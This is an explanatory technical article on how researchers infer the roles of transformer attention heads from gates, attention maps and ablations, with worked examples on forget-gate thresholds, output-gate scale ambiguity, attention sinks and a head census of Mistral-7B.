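# Inferring the roles of attention heads from learned gates and attention maps

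## Attention heads, gates and what it means for a head to have a role

A transformer is the neural network design behind most current language models. It takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and holds a vector (a list of numbers) for each position. Most of the computation at a position uses only that position's own vector. The exceptions are the attention heads, which copy information from earlier positions to the current one. Each layer has several heads working in parallel, and a large model has hundreds or thousands in total.

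Researchers often say that an attention head has a role, such as ignoring distant text or keeping certain tokens available. Specialisation is the general claim that a head performs a stable function different from those of other heads. The evidence comes mostly from attention maps, which record how much weight a head gives to each earlier token, and from gates, which are learned numbers that scale or lower a signal. Some studies also track maps and gates through training. Both are easy to misread, partly because of the arithmetic within a single head.

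### How one head works

Each layer of a transformer adds its output to the vector at each token position rather than overwriting it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running sum the residual stream. They describe an attention head as moving information by reading from the residual stream of one token and writing to that of another.

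At the current position $t$, the head multiplies the vector by a learned matrix to produce a query, $q_t$. For every position $s$ up to and including $t$, two further matrices produce a key, $k_s$, and a value, $v_s$. Query and key together give a raw score, the logit:

$$\ell_{ts} = \frac{q_t \cdot k_s}{\sqrt{d}}$$

Here $d$ is the number of entries in the query. A function called softmax then turns the logits into positive weights that sum to one:

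$$a_{ts} = \frac{e^{\ell_{ts}}}{\sum_{r \le t} e^{\ell_{tr}}}$$

The attention map is the table of all these weights, with a row for each query and a column for each key. Finally the head averages the values using the weights, multiplies the result by an output matrix $W_O$, and adds it to the residual stream along with the outputs of the other heads in the layer:

$$o_t = W_O \sum_{s \le t} a_{ts} v_s$$

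A head's queries and keys determine where information comes from, while its values and output matrix determine what the head copies. Elhage and colleagues stress that the two are completely separable, and the attention map shows only where the information comes from.

Suppose a head can attend to three tokens, whose logits are 2, 1 and 0 from oldest to newest. The exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which sum to 11.11, so the oldest token gets 7.39/11.11, or about two thirds of the weight. Subtracting a penalty of 2 from the oldest token's logit lowers it to 0.

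| | Oldest token | Middle token | Newest token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Weight | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| Logit after the penalty | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Weight after the penalty | 0.21 | 0.58 | 0.21 |

The middle token's weight more than doubles, although the token itself has not changed. Weights must sum to one, so the weight the oldest token loses goes to the others in proportion to the weights they already had. Someone who saw only the last row could not tell whether a penalty had lowered the oldest token's weight or its key had matched the query poorly to begin with.

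If the values in the example are single numbers (3, 1 and 2) and we ignore the output matrix, the head outputs 2.42 without the penalty and 1.64 with it.

### Four places for a gate

One place for a learned variable is the distance over which a head can gather information. Sukhbaatar, Grave and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Attention Span in Transformers*, gave every head its own learned span $z$. They multiplied each exponential in the softmax by a mask, which is a rule or learned function that removes some keys from a head's view, wholly or partly. For a token $x$ positions back, their mask equals

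$$m_z(x) = \min\left[\max\left[\frac{R + z - x}{R},\, 0\right],\, 1\right]$$

with $R$ set to 32. If training settles on a span of 100, tokens up to 100 positions back count in full, a token 116 back counts half, and anything 132 or more back disappears. This is the same kind of operation as the penalty in the example, since halving an exponential lowers the logit by 0.69. A small charge on $z$ during training keeps spans short unless a longer one improves the model's predictions.

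Forget gates also make attention depend on distance, though less rigidly. In *Forgetting Transformer* (Lin, He and colleagues, 2025), each head computes a number between 0 and 1 at every token and uses it to reduce its attention to everything before that token. How fast attention to earlier text fades therefore depends on the content of the text in between.

Some tasks need a gate on individual keys. Liu (2026), in *First Passage Attention*, gives the example of a user who types c, a and t, deletes the t with the backspace key, and types r. A head that should now use c, a and r has to drop the t but keep c and a, which are older. A forget gate at the backspace would lower the weights on c and a as well. Selective Attention, an earlier mechanism that Liu discusses, avoids this by letting later tokens mark particular earlier keys as obsolete. Another, Dynamic Context Pruning, drops individual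 keys to save memory.

An output gate sits after the softmax and scales the head's output. In the worked example, an output gate of 0.5 would cut the output from 2.42 to 1.21 and leave all three weights unchanged. A head can thus have a busy attention map but output almost nothing because its output gate is near zero. The "Pro" version of the Forgetting Transformer has output gates as well as forget gates, so the value of one gate does not fully describe what happens to a head's signal.

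All of these gates train together with the rest of the model, and the other weights adapt to them. A fitted gate arrives later. Xiao, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *DuoAttention*, took finished models, froze every weight, and computed attention twice: once over the full context and once over only the first and the most recent tokens. They then mixed the two results:

$$\text{output} = \alpha \cdot \text{full} + (1 - \alpha) \cdot \text{restricted}$$

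Each gate $\alpha$ starts at 1 and is optimised to keep the model's final internal vectors close to the original ones, with a penalty that favours small gates. $\alpha$ stays high where the restricted view would have changed those vectors too much. A gate fitted this way is a measuring tool, and its value depends on the test text and the size of the penalty.

### Local heads, global heads and the cost of long contexts

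Engineers care about head roles because of memory. While a model generates text, it stores the keys and values of earlier tokens in a key-value cache so that it does not have to recompute them. The cache grows with every token. For Llama-3-8B, an open model with eight billion parameters, DuoAttention reports a cache of at least 137 GB for one million tokens, which exceeds the 80 GB of memory on a single high-end graphics processor.

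A local head uses only recent tokens, while a global head can use the whole context. If most heads are local, the cache can drop their distant keys with little loss. The method in *Full Attention Strikes Back* (2026) keeps the full cache only for a small subset of heads that retrieve distant content. In many models, however, several heads share one set of keys and values, and Ghaddar, Kobyzev and colleagues (2026) point out in *BOSCH* that making one of these heads local saves nothing until the whole group is local.

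Studies define global and local heads differently. *Global Context Guidance for Diffusion Large Language Models* (2026), which concerns models that fill in masked tokens over several passes, defines them by their attention patterns. In each block, the quarter of heads with the highest score for attending far away are global and the quarter with the lowest are local, so every block contains both kinds by construction. DuoAttention uses a causal definition instead. It counts a head as a retrieval head, its term for a global one, if restricting the head's view significantly alters the model's output, whatever the head's attention map looks like.

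Restricting attention heads to recent tokens alone can make a model much worse at predicting text. In *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023) ran Llama-2-13B on a book of 65,000 tokens with a cache of the 1,024 most recent. Perplexity, which is higher when predictions are worse, rose to 5,158. When they kept the first four tokens and the latest 1,020, it was 5.40. Replacing the first four tokens with line breaks gave 5.60, which suggests that the tokens' position mattered much more than their meaning.

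Their explanation is that softmax weights must sum to one even when no earlier token is a good match, so the surplus has to go somewhere, and the first tokens are visible from nearly every later position. An attention sink is a token, usually the first, that receives much attention while contributing little content. If the oldest token in the worked example were a sink with a value of zero, it would take 67% of the attention and add nothing, and the head's output would be only 0.42. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) explains how a sink can reduce a head's output in this way, much as an output gate does.

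The four tokens that Xiao, Tian and colleagues kept are also protected tokens, which stay available to a head however old they are. A rule exempts these four from removal. A head can also learn to keep a token, but this is harder to establish because a large weight on an old token may only be an attention sink.

### Three strengths of claim

A statement such as "this head tracks distant text" can mean several things, and they need different evidence.

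The weakest claim about a head's role is that the head shows a pattern on some inputs, and one attention map is enough to support it. In *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024) show that such a pattern can disappear on other inputs. They counted a head as having a sink when the first token's average weight exceeded 0.3. In LLaMA3-8B, 99% of heads met that test on natural text and 91% on random tokens, but none did on a single repeated token. Identical tokens at the start of a sequence end up with identical internal vectors in these models, so the first no longer stands out. Testing only on ordinary prose, in any domain, would have made the sink look like a fixed property of the heads.

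A stronger claim is that the pattern is stable across inputs and across seeds (the numbers that fix the random choices in a training run). There is fairly good evidence that local and global heads are stable across inputs. In *Autonomy-of-Heads* (2026), each head's average attention distance stays largely consistent from contexts of 4,000 tokens to contexts of 100,000.

Comparing training runs with different random seeds is a harder test. Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, trained 26 designs of small GPT-style models, with up to 50 seeds for each. They matched each head in one run to the head with the most similar attention maps in the same layer of every other run, with identical maps scoring 1. In an eight-layer model, the average score was about 1.0 in the first layer and 0.70 in the fifth. Similarity fell sharply as prompts grew from 5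 to 50 tokens, which is still very short. Switching the optimiser to AdamW made heads in the deeper models noticeably more stable and barely affected prediction quality, so some of the instability comes from the training setup. The score compares only attention maps, so two heads that both send nearly all their weight to the first token would count as a close match even if they copied different information.

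The strongest claim about a head's role is that the model depends on the head for that function, and attention maps alone cannot establish this. The usual test is ablation, which means removing or replacing a component's output and measuring how the model's behaviour changes. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) lists the common variants: setting the output to zero, replacing it with an average over other inputs, or substituting the output from one other input. Setting the output to zero may exaggerate the head's importance by pushing the model into states that never occur in normal use. Later components may also compensate for the missing head, which makes it look less important than it is.

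Even a clean ablation shows only that a head matters for something. Evidence for a specific role has to come from a test that targets that role. One way is to leave the head in place but let it attend only to the first and most recent tokens, which limits its reach and changes little else. *Autonomy-of-Heads* did this to the heads that tend to attend farthest, and retrieval accuracy quickly collapsed. Doing it to the other heads had little impact. Another way is to vary the task. *Global Context Guidance for Diffusion Large Language Models* found that pruning global heads hurt performance much more than pruning local ones, and that the gap widened as the relevant evidence moved farther from the token to be filled in. The widening gap is the stronger evidence for a role, because heads that were merely important in general would not obviously produce it.

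A head can have a clear attention pattern without the model depending on it. In *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026), ablating the heads with the highest first-token scores consistently made minimal difference, although their pattern is about as clear as a head can have. Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, distinguish between plausibility, where an explanation fits human intuition, and faithfulness, where it correctly predicts what an intervention will do. A model can also depend on heads that are unstable across seeds. Bali and colleagues found that unstable heads tended to matter more in later layers, although the correlations were small and noisy.

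Dependence on a head also varies with the state of the other heads. Ghaddar and colleagues found that a head's local or global behaviour can change once other heads can no longer attend to distant tokens. When they searched for the best set of heads to restrict, many heads that were in the set when half of all heads were restricted were no longer in it when the share was higher.

These distinctions matter more to interpretability researchers than to engineers, who can simply check whether the compressed model still works. Elhage and colleagues hope to reverse-engineer models into steps that people can follow, partly to explain safety problems and anticipate new ones. Heads with known roles would be natural parts of such an account, but the head may not be the right part. *When Is an Attention Head a Computational Unit?* describes transformers trained on artificial sequences for which the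 correct computation was known in advance. Sometimes a head handled one piece of that computation. In other cases several heads shared a piece, or one head contributed to several. Individual heads could look uninterpretable while their combined output carried out exactly the computation that theory predicted.

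## What a gate's value can and cannot show in principle

Gates look easier to interpret than attention maps because each one is a single number between 0 and 1. But a low forget gate shows that a head ignores distant text only if the gate's value is below a threshold that depends on the head. A head with an output gate near 0 can still have a large effect, because training can shrink the gate and enlarge other weights to compensate.

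### How a forget gate changes the logits

In the Forgetting Transformer, each head computes its gate at token $r$ from the vector $x_r$ at that position:

$$f_r = \sigma(w_f \cdot x_r + b_f)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the sigmoid, a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The vector $w_f$ and the number $b_f$ are learned, and each head has its own. When the query at position $t$ looks back at the key at position $s$, the head multiplies that key's exponential by every gate after $s$. Lin and colleagues show that this is the same as adding a bias to the logit:

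$$a_{ts} \propto e^{\ell_{ts} + D_{ts}}, \qquad D_{ts} = \sum_{r=s+1}^{t} \log f_r$$

The logarithm of a number below 1 is negative, so each token in between lowers the logit further. The current token's key has a bias of zero.

Attention weights depend on content scores (the logits before the bias) as well as gates, so a low gate alone does not determine where attention goes. If every gate equals 0.99, each one adds about −0.01 to the bias, and a key 1,000 tokens back has a bias of about −10. With equal content scores, that key would get about 0.00004 times the weight of the current token. If the old key's content score were 10 higher, the two weights would be about equal.

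An old token usually shares attention with many recent tokens, which reduces its weight further. Suppose all the other tokens have the same content score. Their decay factors are 1, 0.99, 0.99² and so on, which sum to about 100. The token 1,000 positions back needs a content score 10 higher than the others to get about 1% of the attention, and about 14.7 higher to get half.

Averaging a head's gates can also mislead. A hundred gates of 0.99 have a mean of 0.99, and so do 99 gates of 1 and one of 0.0001. The total bias is −1.0 in the first case and −9.2 in the second, where one token has cut the head off from almost everything before it. Averaging the logarithms instead avoids this mistake.

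We can infer even less from a gate near 1. It lets the head attend to distant text, but the queries and keys may still favour the previous token, in which case the attention map will look local.

### A threshold that rules attention out

There is a point beyond which no content score can rescue a distant key. Lin, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Computation Pruning for the Forgetting Transformer*, derived it in order to skip computations that cannot matter. Suppose that no content score in the head is larger than $U$ or smaller than $-U$. The softmax denominator includes the current token's own term, which has no bias, so

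$$a_{ts} \le \frac{e^{\ell_{ts} + D_{ts}}}{e^{\ell_{tt}}} \le e^{2U + D_{ts}}$$

They then set the threshold

$$\delta = -2U - \log L + \log \varepsilon$$

where $L$ is the length of the sequence and $\varepsilon$ is the share of attention they are willing to lose. Any key whose bias is below $\delta$ has a weight below $\varepsilon / L$. There are at most $L$ such keys, so together they receive less than $\varepsilon$. The term $2U$ covers the largest lead that an old key could have over the current token, and $\log L$ covers the chance that many tiny weights add up.

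The limit $U$ is easy to obtain in these models because they normalise queries and keys before multiplying them. If $\gamma_q$ and $\gamma_k$ are the largest learned scaling factors in that step, then $U = \gamma_q \gamma_k \sqrt{d}$. The heads have 64 entries per query, so factors of 1 would give $U = 8$. With $L = 4096$ and $\varepsilon = e^{-10}$, which is the setting in the paper and about 0.000045, the threshold is

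$$\delta = -16 - 8.3 - 10 \approx -34.3$$

| Constant gate | Bias after 100 tokens | Bias after 1,000 tokens | Distance at which the bias passes −34.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.999 | −0.1 | −1.0 | Never within 4,096 tokens |
| 0.99 | −1.0 | −10.1 | About 3,400 tokens |
| 0.9 | −10.5 | −105 | 326 tokens |
| 0.5 | −69 | −693 | 50 tokens |

A head with a constant gate of 0.9 thus cannot make meaningful use of tokens more than 326 positions back, whatever its queries and keys are. Removing weights that sum to $\varepsilon$ moves the weighted average of the values by at most $2\varepsilon$ times the length of the longest value vector. With a constant gate of 0.99, the guarantee applies only to queries in the last sixth of a 4,096-token sequence, because earlier queries have no keys far enough back. With a constant gate above about 0.992, it applies to no query in the sequence.

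The same gate value also has different effects in different heads. If smaller scaling factors gave another head $U = 2$, its threshold would be −22.3, and at a gate of 0.99 it would lose distant keys after about 2,200 tokens instead of 3,400. It is therefore unsafe to compare two heads' gates without also comparing the ranges of their content scores.

The threshold assumes the worst case, in which the old key has the highest possible content score and the current token the lowest. Real heads seem to be far from this case. Lin, Obando-Ceron and colleagues raised $\varepsilon$ to $e^{-1}$ in a model with 125 million parameters, which in theory lets the method discard more than a third of a head's attention, and saw no effect on language modelling. They suggest that only unlikely combinations of gates, queries and keys would come near the limit. Passing the threshold therefore shows that a head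 ignores distant text, but failing is very weak evidence that it uses distant text. The test is still usable despite being strict, because the method sorted most heads in a larger model into clearly local and clearly global ones.

### Differences that the designer sets

Heads can also differ in how far they look because someone decided that they should. ALiBi, short for attention with linear biases, is an older method that subtracts a penalty from each logit in proportion to the key's distance. Each head $h$ has its own slope $m_h$, which does not depend on the text:

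$$\text{bias}_{ts} = -m_h (t - s)$$

A constant forget gate gives exactly the ALiBi bias. If $f = e^{-m_h}$ at every token, each logarithm is $-m_h$, and the sum over $t - s$ tokens is $-m_h(t - s)$. Lin and colleagues point out the equivalence, and *Group Representational Position Encoding* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) derives it again within a general theory of how models represent position.

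Suppose a designer gives three heads slopes of 1/2, 1/16 and 1/256. The equivalent forget gates are 0.61, 0.94 and 0.996. With the values of $U$, $L$ and $\varepsilon$ used above, the first head loses everything more than 69 tokens back, the second loses everything more than about 550 tokens back, and the third can reach the whole sequence. Someone measuring these heads after training would correctly report a local head and a head with global reach. But the heads differed in this way before training, so the difference is no evidence that training gave them different roles.

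Learned gates have a milder form of the same problem. When $w_f$ is close to zero, the gate is roughly $\sigma(b_f)$ at every token, and the head behaves like an ALiBi head with a slope of $-\log \sigma(b_f)$. If $b_f$ has also barely moved from its initial value, the designer mostly set the head's reach by choosing that value. Comparing gates before and after training would reveal this, as would measuring how much a head's gate varies with the text, since a fixed slope produces no variation.

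It is not clear how much models gain from learning these differences. Lin and colleagues found that gates that depend on the text performed better than ALiBi. Zhang and colleagues trained 770-million-parameter models with each method and got nearly the same average on seven standard tests, 56.44% for ALiBi and 56.30% for forget gates. Those tests use short prompts, where distant text hardly matters, so the similar scores are weak evidence about long contexts. They do suggest that a sensible fixed spread of distances can perform well.

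### Why only a run of recent tokens survives

The bias can only fall as more tokens arrive, so older keys always have a bias at least as low as newer ones. Any cut-off on the bias, such as $\delta$, therefore keeps an unbroken run of tokens that ends at the current one. The length of the run can vary with the text, but a token that drops out never returns. *A Self-Pruning Transformer* (2026), a proposal for shrinking the key-value cache, relies on this property of forget gates, noting that sufficiently decayed keys stay decayed and are therefore safe to delete.

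This is also why a forget gate cannot drop the deleted t in the backspace example while keeping the older c and a. Take any two earlier keys, an older one at $s$ and a newer one at $u$. The ratio of their weights is

$$\frac{a_{ts}}{a_{tu}} = e^{\ell_{ts} - \ell_{tu}} \prod_{r=s+1}^{u} f_r$$

The ratio of the two keys' weights depends only on the gates between them, because every gate after $u$ multiplies both weights equally and cancels. The gate at the backspace comes after c, a and t, so it cannot change how attention divides among them. A low gate at the t would lower c and a relative to t, which is the opposite of what the head needs.

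The content scores could still rank the surviving keys above the deleted ones, because the query can depend on everything the user has typed. But Liu shows that this requires larger queries and keys as the number of keys grows. If a sequence has $r$ keys and later tokens may delete any of the first $r - 1$, a head with forget gates needs queries and keys with at least $r - 2$ entries to rank them correctly in every case. The proof assumes that each key depends only on its token and position, and each gate only on its token, which fits a first layer better than a deep one. Liu also trained single layers on the task. With four entries per query and ten or more keys, heads with forget gates failed on all 15 seeds, and with $r + 2$ entries they succeeded on all of them.

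Forget gates cannot remove a newer token while sparing an older one, though gates in other designs, such as Liu's First Passage Attention, can. So if a head with forget gates attends to an old token and skips newer ones, its queries and keys must be responsible, and the gates alone cannot show that a token is protected.

### Why the size of an output gate means little

A forget gate at least has a fixed unit, since its logarithm adds directly to a logit. An output gate lacks even that. With a constant output gate $g$, the head adds

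$$o_t = g\, W_O \sum_{s \le t} a_{ts} v_s$$

to the residual stream. Halving $g$ and doubling every entry of $W_O$ leaves the output exactly as it was. In the earlier worked example, doubling the output matrix would cancel the gate of 0.5 and bring the output back to 2.42. When the gate and the matrix train together, the model's predictions depend only on their product, so a gate of 0.1 in one head and 0.8 in another does not show that the second head contributes more.

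Liu, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Efficient Convolutional Networks through Network Slimming*, pruned image-recognition networks by giving each channel (one of the parallel feature maps in a layer) a learned scaling factor, penalising large factors during training, and removing the channels whose factors ended up small. They warn that such factors are "not meaningful" as a measure of importance in a network without normalisation, because smaller factors with larger weights give the same result. They therefore use the factors that sit directly after batch normalisation, which brings every channel to a standard spread.

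Even when the input to the factor is normalised, the weights after it can offset a change in its value. In *Rethinking the Smaller-Norm-Less-Informative Assumption in Channel Pruning of Convolution Layers*, Ye, Lu and colleagues (2018) show that multiplying the factor by $\alpha$ and dividing the next layer's weights by $\alpha$ leaves the output unchanged. They avoid the problem by requiring normalisation in the next layer too. That remedy does not carry over well to attention heads, because each head's gated output passes through $W_O$ and the results from all heads are summed before any later normalisation. That normalisation therefore cannot separate one head's gate from its output weights.

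Penalizing large gates does not solve the problem either. Ye and colleagues consider a network with a penalty on the weights of every other layer. Shrinking those weights and enlarging the unpenalized ones to compensate can make the penalty arbitrarily small without changing the function the network computes. In a transformer trained with a penalty on its output gates, small gates may likewise be offset by larger output matrices.

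Other measures of head importance have a similar weakness. Some pruning methods rank heads by the size of their gradients, which measure how strongly the training loss responds to small changes in each weight. *Same Function, Different Gradients* (Kim, 2026) changes these gradients without changing the model's predictions. It multiplies a head's query weights by a constant and divides its key weights by the same constant, or does the same with its value and output weights. In the paper's most extreme case, two versions of a sentiment classifier made identical predictions before pruning. Pruning 22 heads from each by gradient size removed sets that differed in four heads, and accuracy fell to 50.92% in one version but was 94.84% in the other.

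Kim chose those rescalings deliberately. In eight public models, factors between 0.837 and 1.077 were enough to balance the paired weights, so ordinary training seems to leave them fairly even. There is less reason to expect this balance between a gate and an output matrix, because they are different kinds of parameter.

An output gate that varies from token to token is more informative than a fixed one, because rescaling it by a constant leaves the ratio between two tokens unchanged. If a head's gate is ten times higher on names than on commas, it lets ten times as much through on names. One can also measure the length of the vector the head adds to the residual stream, which does not depend on how training split the scale between the gate and the head's weights. Neither measurement shows that later layers use what the head adds.

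### Why fitted gates have a scale

Fitted gates avoid the ambiguity because the rest of the model is frozen, so the output matrix cannot grow to compensate for a small gate. In *Causal Head Gating*, Nam, Conklin and colleagues (2025) placed a gate between 0 and 1 on the output of each head in a trained model. At 1 the head contributes its full original output, at 0.5 it contributes half, and at 0 it contributes nothing. Rescaling the value and output weights in Kim's way before fitting the gates would not matter, since the head's contribution would be the same.

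Even when the scale is known, a gate's value can be misread. A fitted gate can be near 1 because the head is needed for the task, or because the head makes no difference and fitting leaves the gate near its starting value. Nam and colleagues distinguish these cases by fitting the gates twice, once with a slight push towards 1 and once with a slight push towards 0. A gate stays high both times if its head is needed, but follows the push if its head is irrelevant.

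### A direct test with gates on input features

The scale argument shows that jointly trained gates can be misleading, but not that they are in practice. Deshmukh, Brenner and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Gate-Based Feature Importance in Simulation-Based Inference for EEG*, using a setting where it was feasible to measure importance directly. Their gates acted on input features, not attention heads.

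EEG records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. The researchers simulated it with a standard model of a small patch of cortex, then trained a network to infer four settings of the simulation from the signal, such as the strength of the connections between neurons. The network received seven summary features of the signal from each of five electrodes. A small gating network, trained together with the rest of the model, computed a weight between 0 and 1 for each feature and multiplied the feature by it. In one version the seven weights were independent. In the other, a softmax made them sum to 1, so one weight could rise only if others fell.

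For comparison, they removed one feature at a time, retrained the whole network from scratch, and recorded how much worse it recovered the four settings, as measured by $R^2$, which is 1 for perfect recovery. They repeated everything with nine seeds. To calculate a feature's importance from the gates, they multiplied its gate by the size of the feature and averaged the result over the test data.

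| Feature | Drop in $R^2$ when removed | Rank by removal | Rank by independent gates | Rank by competing gates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total signal power | 0.210 | 1 | 7 | 6 |
| Kurtosis | 0.042 | 2 | 6 | 7 |
| Skewness | 0.041 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Hjorth complexity | 0.041 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Hjorth mobility | 0.031 | 5 | 1 | 2 |
| Dominant frequency | 0.012 | 6 | 2 | 1 |
| Spectral slope | 0.002 | 7 | 5 | 3 |

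Total signal power mattered about five times as much as any other feature, yet its gate value ranked last or second to last. The rank correlation between the features' importance and their gate values, which is 1 for identical orders and −1 for reversed ones, averaged −0.607 for independent gates and −0.556 for competing gates. It was negative for all nine seeds in both versions. Poor training does not explain this, since $R^2$ was 0.791 without gates, 0.792 with independent gates and 0.761 with competing ones.

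Part of the disagreement comes from multiplying each gate by the size of its feature. Using the gate values alone weakens the correlations to −0.298 and −0.214, but they are still negative, so the raw gates were no guide to importance either.

Removing one feature at a time, as the benchmark does, understates the importance of features that overlap, because the network can fall back on whichever remains. Dominant frequency and Hjorth mobility both describe how fast the signal oscillates, so each may matter more than the small drop from removing it suggests. But overlap cannot explain why the gates ranked total signal power near the bottom, since the network clearly had no good substitute for it. The scale problem may explain that ranking, because later layers can amplify a feature that the gate has shrunk. Deshmukh and colleagues mention that such scales may be impossible to determine, but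 they did not establish what their gate values reflected.

The two kinds of gate did agree fairly well with each other (correlation 0.643). Someone who had trained both versions but skipped the retraining could easily have taken that agreement as confirmation. Gate values for attention heads can mislead in the same way, because they can be stable across seeds even when the model doesn't depend on the heads with the highest values. An experiment on seven features of simulated EEG cannot show how often this happens with head gates.

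## Attention maps of trained models: observation without intervention

Many language models have no gates on their heads, so researchers infer a head's role from its attention maps. They run the trained model on a sample of text, record the maps, and either summarize each head's maps with a few numbers or inspect them by eye.

### Scores for distance

The simplest score is the share of a head's attention that falls inside a recent window. Ghaddar and colleagues add up the attention a head gives to keys exactly $d$ positions back, over all queries in a sample of text, and divide by the head's total to get $p(d)$. For a window of $W$ tokens, the head's locality score is

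$$s = \sum_{d=0}^{W-1} p(d)$$

and $1 - s$ is the share outside the window. They also tried the distance to the key with the highest weight. *Attention Illuminates LLM Reasoning* (2025) uses the average distance, and calls roughly the lowest 30% of heads local and the highest 30% global.

These scores can rank two heads in opposite orders. For example, head A might give 90% of its attention to the previous token and 10% to a token 10,000 positions back, while head B gives all of its attention to a token 500 positions back.

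| | Share outside the last 128 tokens | Average distance | Distance of the highest weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head A | 10% | About 1,000 | 1 |
| Head B | 100% | 500 | 500 |

Head A is the more global by average distance, and head B by the other two scores.

Attention sinks distort all three. At position 10,000, a head that gives 60% of its attention to the first token has an average distance of about 6,000, even if the rest goes to the previous token. A head that contributes almost nothing can look strongly global unless the researcher excludes sinks.

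Heads that pass the same cut-off also differ in importance. When *Global Context Guidance for Diffusion Large Language Models* removed the global heads from one block at a time, the damage varied substantially between blocks.

### Scores for a known pattern

Other scores measure how closely a map fits a pattern the researcher chose in advance. The best-known pattern is induction. If a text contains A followed by B, and A then appears again, an induction head attends from the second A back to B and makes the model more likely to predict B. The induction score is the head's average attention weight over such pairs of positions.

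In *The Anxiety of Influence*, Balogh (2026) looked for heads that detect whether the current token has appeared before. Each head's score is its attention from a repeated word to that word's first occurrence, divided by its attention from a new word to a random earlier position. Four of GPT-2 small's 144 heads scored between 51 and 146, and the next highest scored 2.7.

Balogh later withdrew the label from one of the four heads. The hypothesis was that these heads work like Bloom filters, data structures that use very little memory to record which items have been added and that give more false alarms as they fill up. A head gave a false alarm if it put more than 10% of its attention on the earlier text when the current word was new. For one head in layer 3, false alarms rose with the number of different words almost exactly as the formula for Bloom filters predicts ($R^2 = 0.99$). But the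 texts with more different words were also longer. When Balogh fixed the length at 200 tokens, the head gave false alarms every time, even with only five different words. Ordinary heads chosen as controls did the same, so the head attends to earlier text in general.

The same test casts some doubt on another of the four heads. Its false alarm rate was 63% with five different words and 100% with fifty, so the head can't be distinguished from the controls by this measure in a text of normal length. Balogh interprets the rise as a small filter filling up. The evidence is much better for the other two heads, whose false alarm rates stayed at or below 4% with 180 different words.

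### A census of Mistral-7B

A score for one pattern does not describe the rest of a head's attention. Oskin (2026), in *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models*, classified all the attention in all 1,024 heads of the open model Mistral-7B. Oskin assigned each head's attention to one of twelve operations according to where the key was, such as the previous token, an induction target or the start of a sentence. The text was 100 windows of 2,048 tokens from four novels, with 102,400 queries in total.

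The census counts sinks separately. Oskin defined them as the marker that opens the text, the first 64 positions, line breaks, and any key that received more than 5% of a window's attention. Together they received 60% of all attention, with the share ranging from 35% in some layers to 84% in layer 2. The definition is broad, since a content word that many queries needed could also exceed 5%.

| Where the attention went | Share of non-sink attention |
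|---|---|
| The current token itself | 7.2% |
| The previous token | 8.1% |
| 2 to 8 tokens back | 18.1% |
| 9 to 16 tokens back | 6.4% |
| 17 to 64 tokens back | 12.7% |
| Content words 65 or more tokens back | 18.4% |
| Induction targets and earlier occurrences of the current token | 5.9% |
| Sentence starts, numbers, formatting and matching quotation marks | 5.8% |
| Function words 65 or more tokens back (none of the twelve operations) | 17.3% |

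About half of the non-sink attention stayed within 64 tokens. Distant content words received 18.4% of the non-sink attention, or about 7% of all attention including sinks.

Very few heads specialised in one operation. In the median head, the largest operation accounted for only 23% of non-sink attention. Oskin classed one head as nearly pure, 18 as mixed and 1,005 as diffuse. The result depends on how finely the operations are divided. When they were merged into four families, 191 heads were nearly pure local heads, 159 mixed two families, and 674 combined local attention with attention to distant content and function words. "Local head" therefore fairly describes many heads in this model, but "previous-token head" fits hardly any.

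Ranking heads by their largest operation gives a different result, with distant content first for 490 heads, nearly half of the total. But that category covers most of the window, while "the previous token" covers a single position, so even a head that spread its attention evenly would be classed under distant content. "Distant" here means only 65 or more tokens back, and Oskin notes that the figures for sinks and distant content depend on the window's length.

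Oskin then tested which heads' attention helps to predict the next token. The most useful rule takes sixteen heads, finds the earlier occurrence of the current token that they attend to, and predicts the token that followed it. Oskin chose the heads on half of the novels, tested them on the other half, and swapped the halves. Thirteen heads, all in layers 15 to 22, were among the sixteen both times. The rule raised a simple word-based predictor's agreement with Mistral's top prediction by about 1.6 percentage points. Copying from the most recent occurrence instead added 0.6 to 0.7 points, and the best rule that used only the text added just under 1 point.

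All thirteen heads attended more strongly when a longer stretch of text matched. The most extreme head gave an induction target 21 times its average attention at that distance when one token matched, and 176 times when two did. But the heads did not rely on matching phrases alone. Oskin examined cases where they selected a useful occurrence that a rule based on the longest matching phrase missed. In nearly four fifths of these, the text before the selected occurrence did not share even one preceding token with the current text.

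This is better evidence of the heads' function than a distance score is, because it links their attention to what the model predicts. But Oskin did not ablate these heads, so Mistral may reach the same predictions in another way.

In the census's one intervention, Oskin spread heads' sink attention evenly over the last 64 keys. This hurt the model more than setting the heads' output to zero. If the sink attention were unused, moving it should have done little harm. The test covered only layers 0 and 8, but the result fits the view that a head uses a sink to avoid adding unwanted content.

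### Heads that match by meaning or sound

Categories fixed in advance can miss what a head responds to. *HeadVis*, a tool from the AI company Anthropic, lets researchers inspect heads manually instead. It shows the passages where a head attends most strongly and can break a logit down into pairs of features. A feature is a direction in the model's internal vectors that tends to correspond to a recognisable property of the text. Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) used the tool on heads in Claude Haiku 3.5.

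They found induction heads throughout the model, but the standard induction score tracked only those that match identical tokens. In the middle layers, many heads match more loosely. In one poem, a head attended from the end of "gleam" to the line break after "dream", although "gleam" had not appeared before. The features showed that the head was matching an "ee" sound at the end of a line. It then copied the line break, as an ordinary induction head would. Other heads matched words across languages, or "aunt" with "uncle". A head with a low induction score may therefore still do induction.

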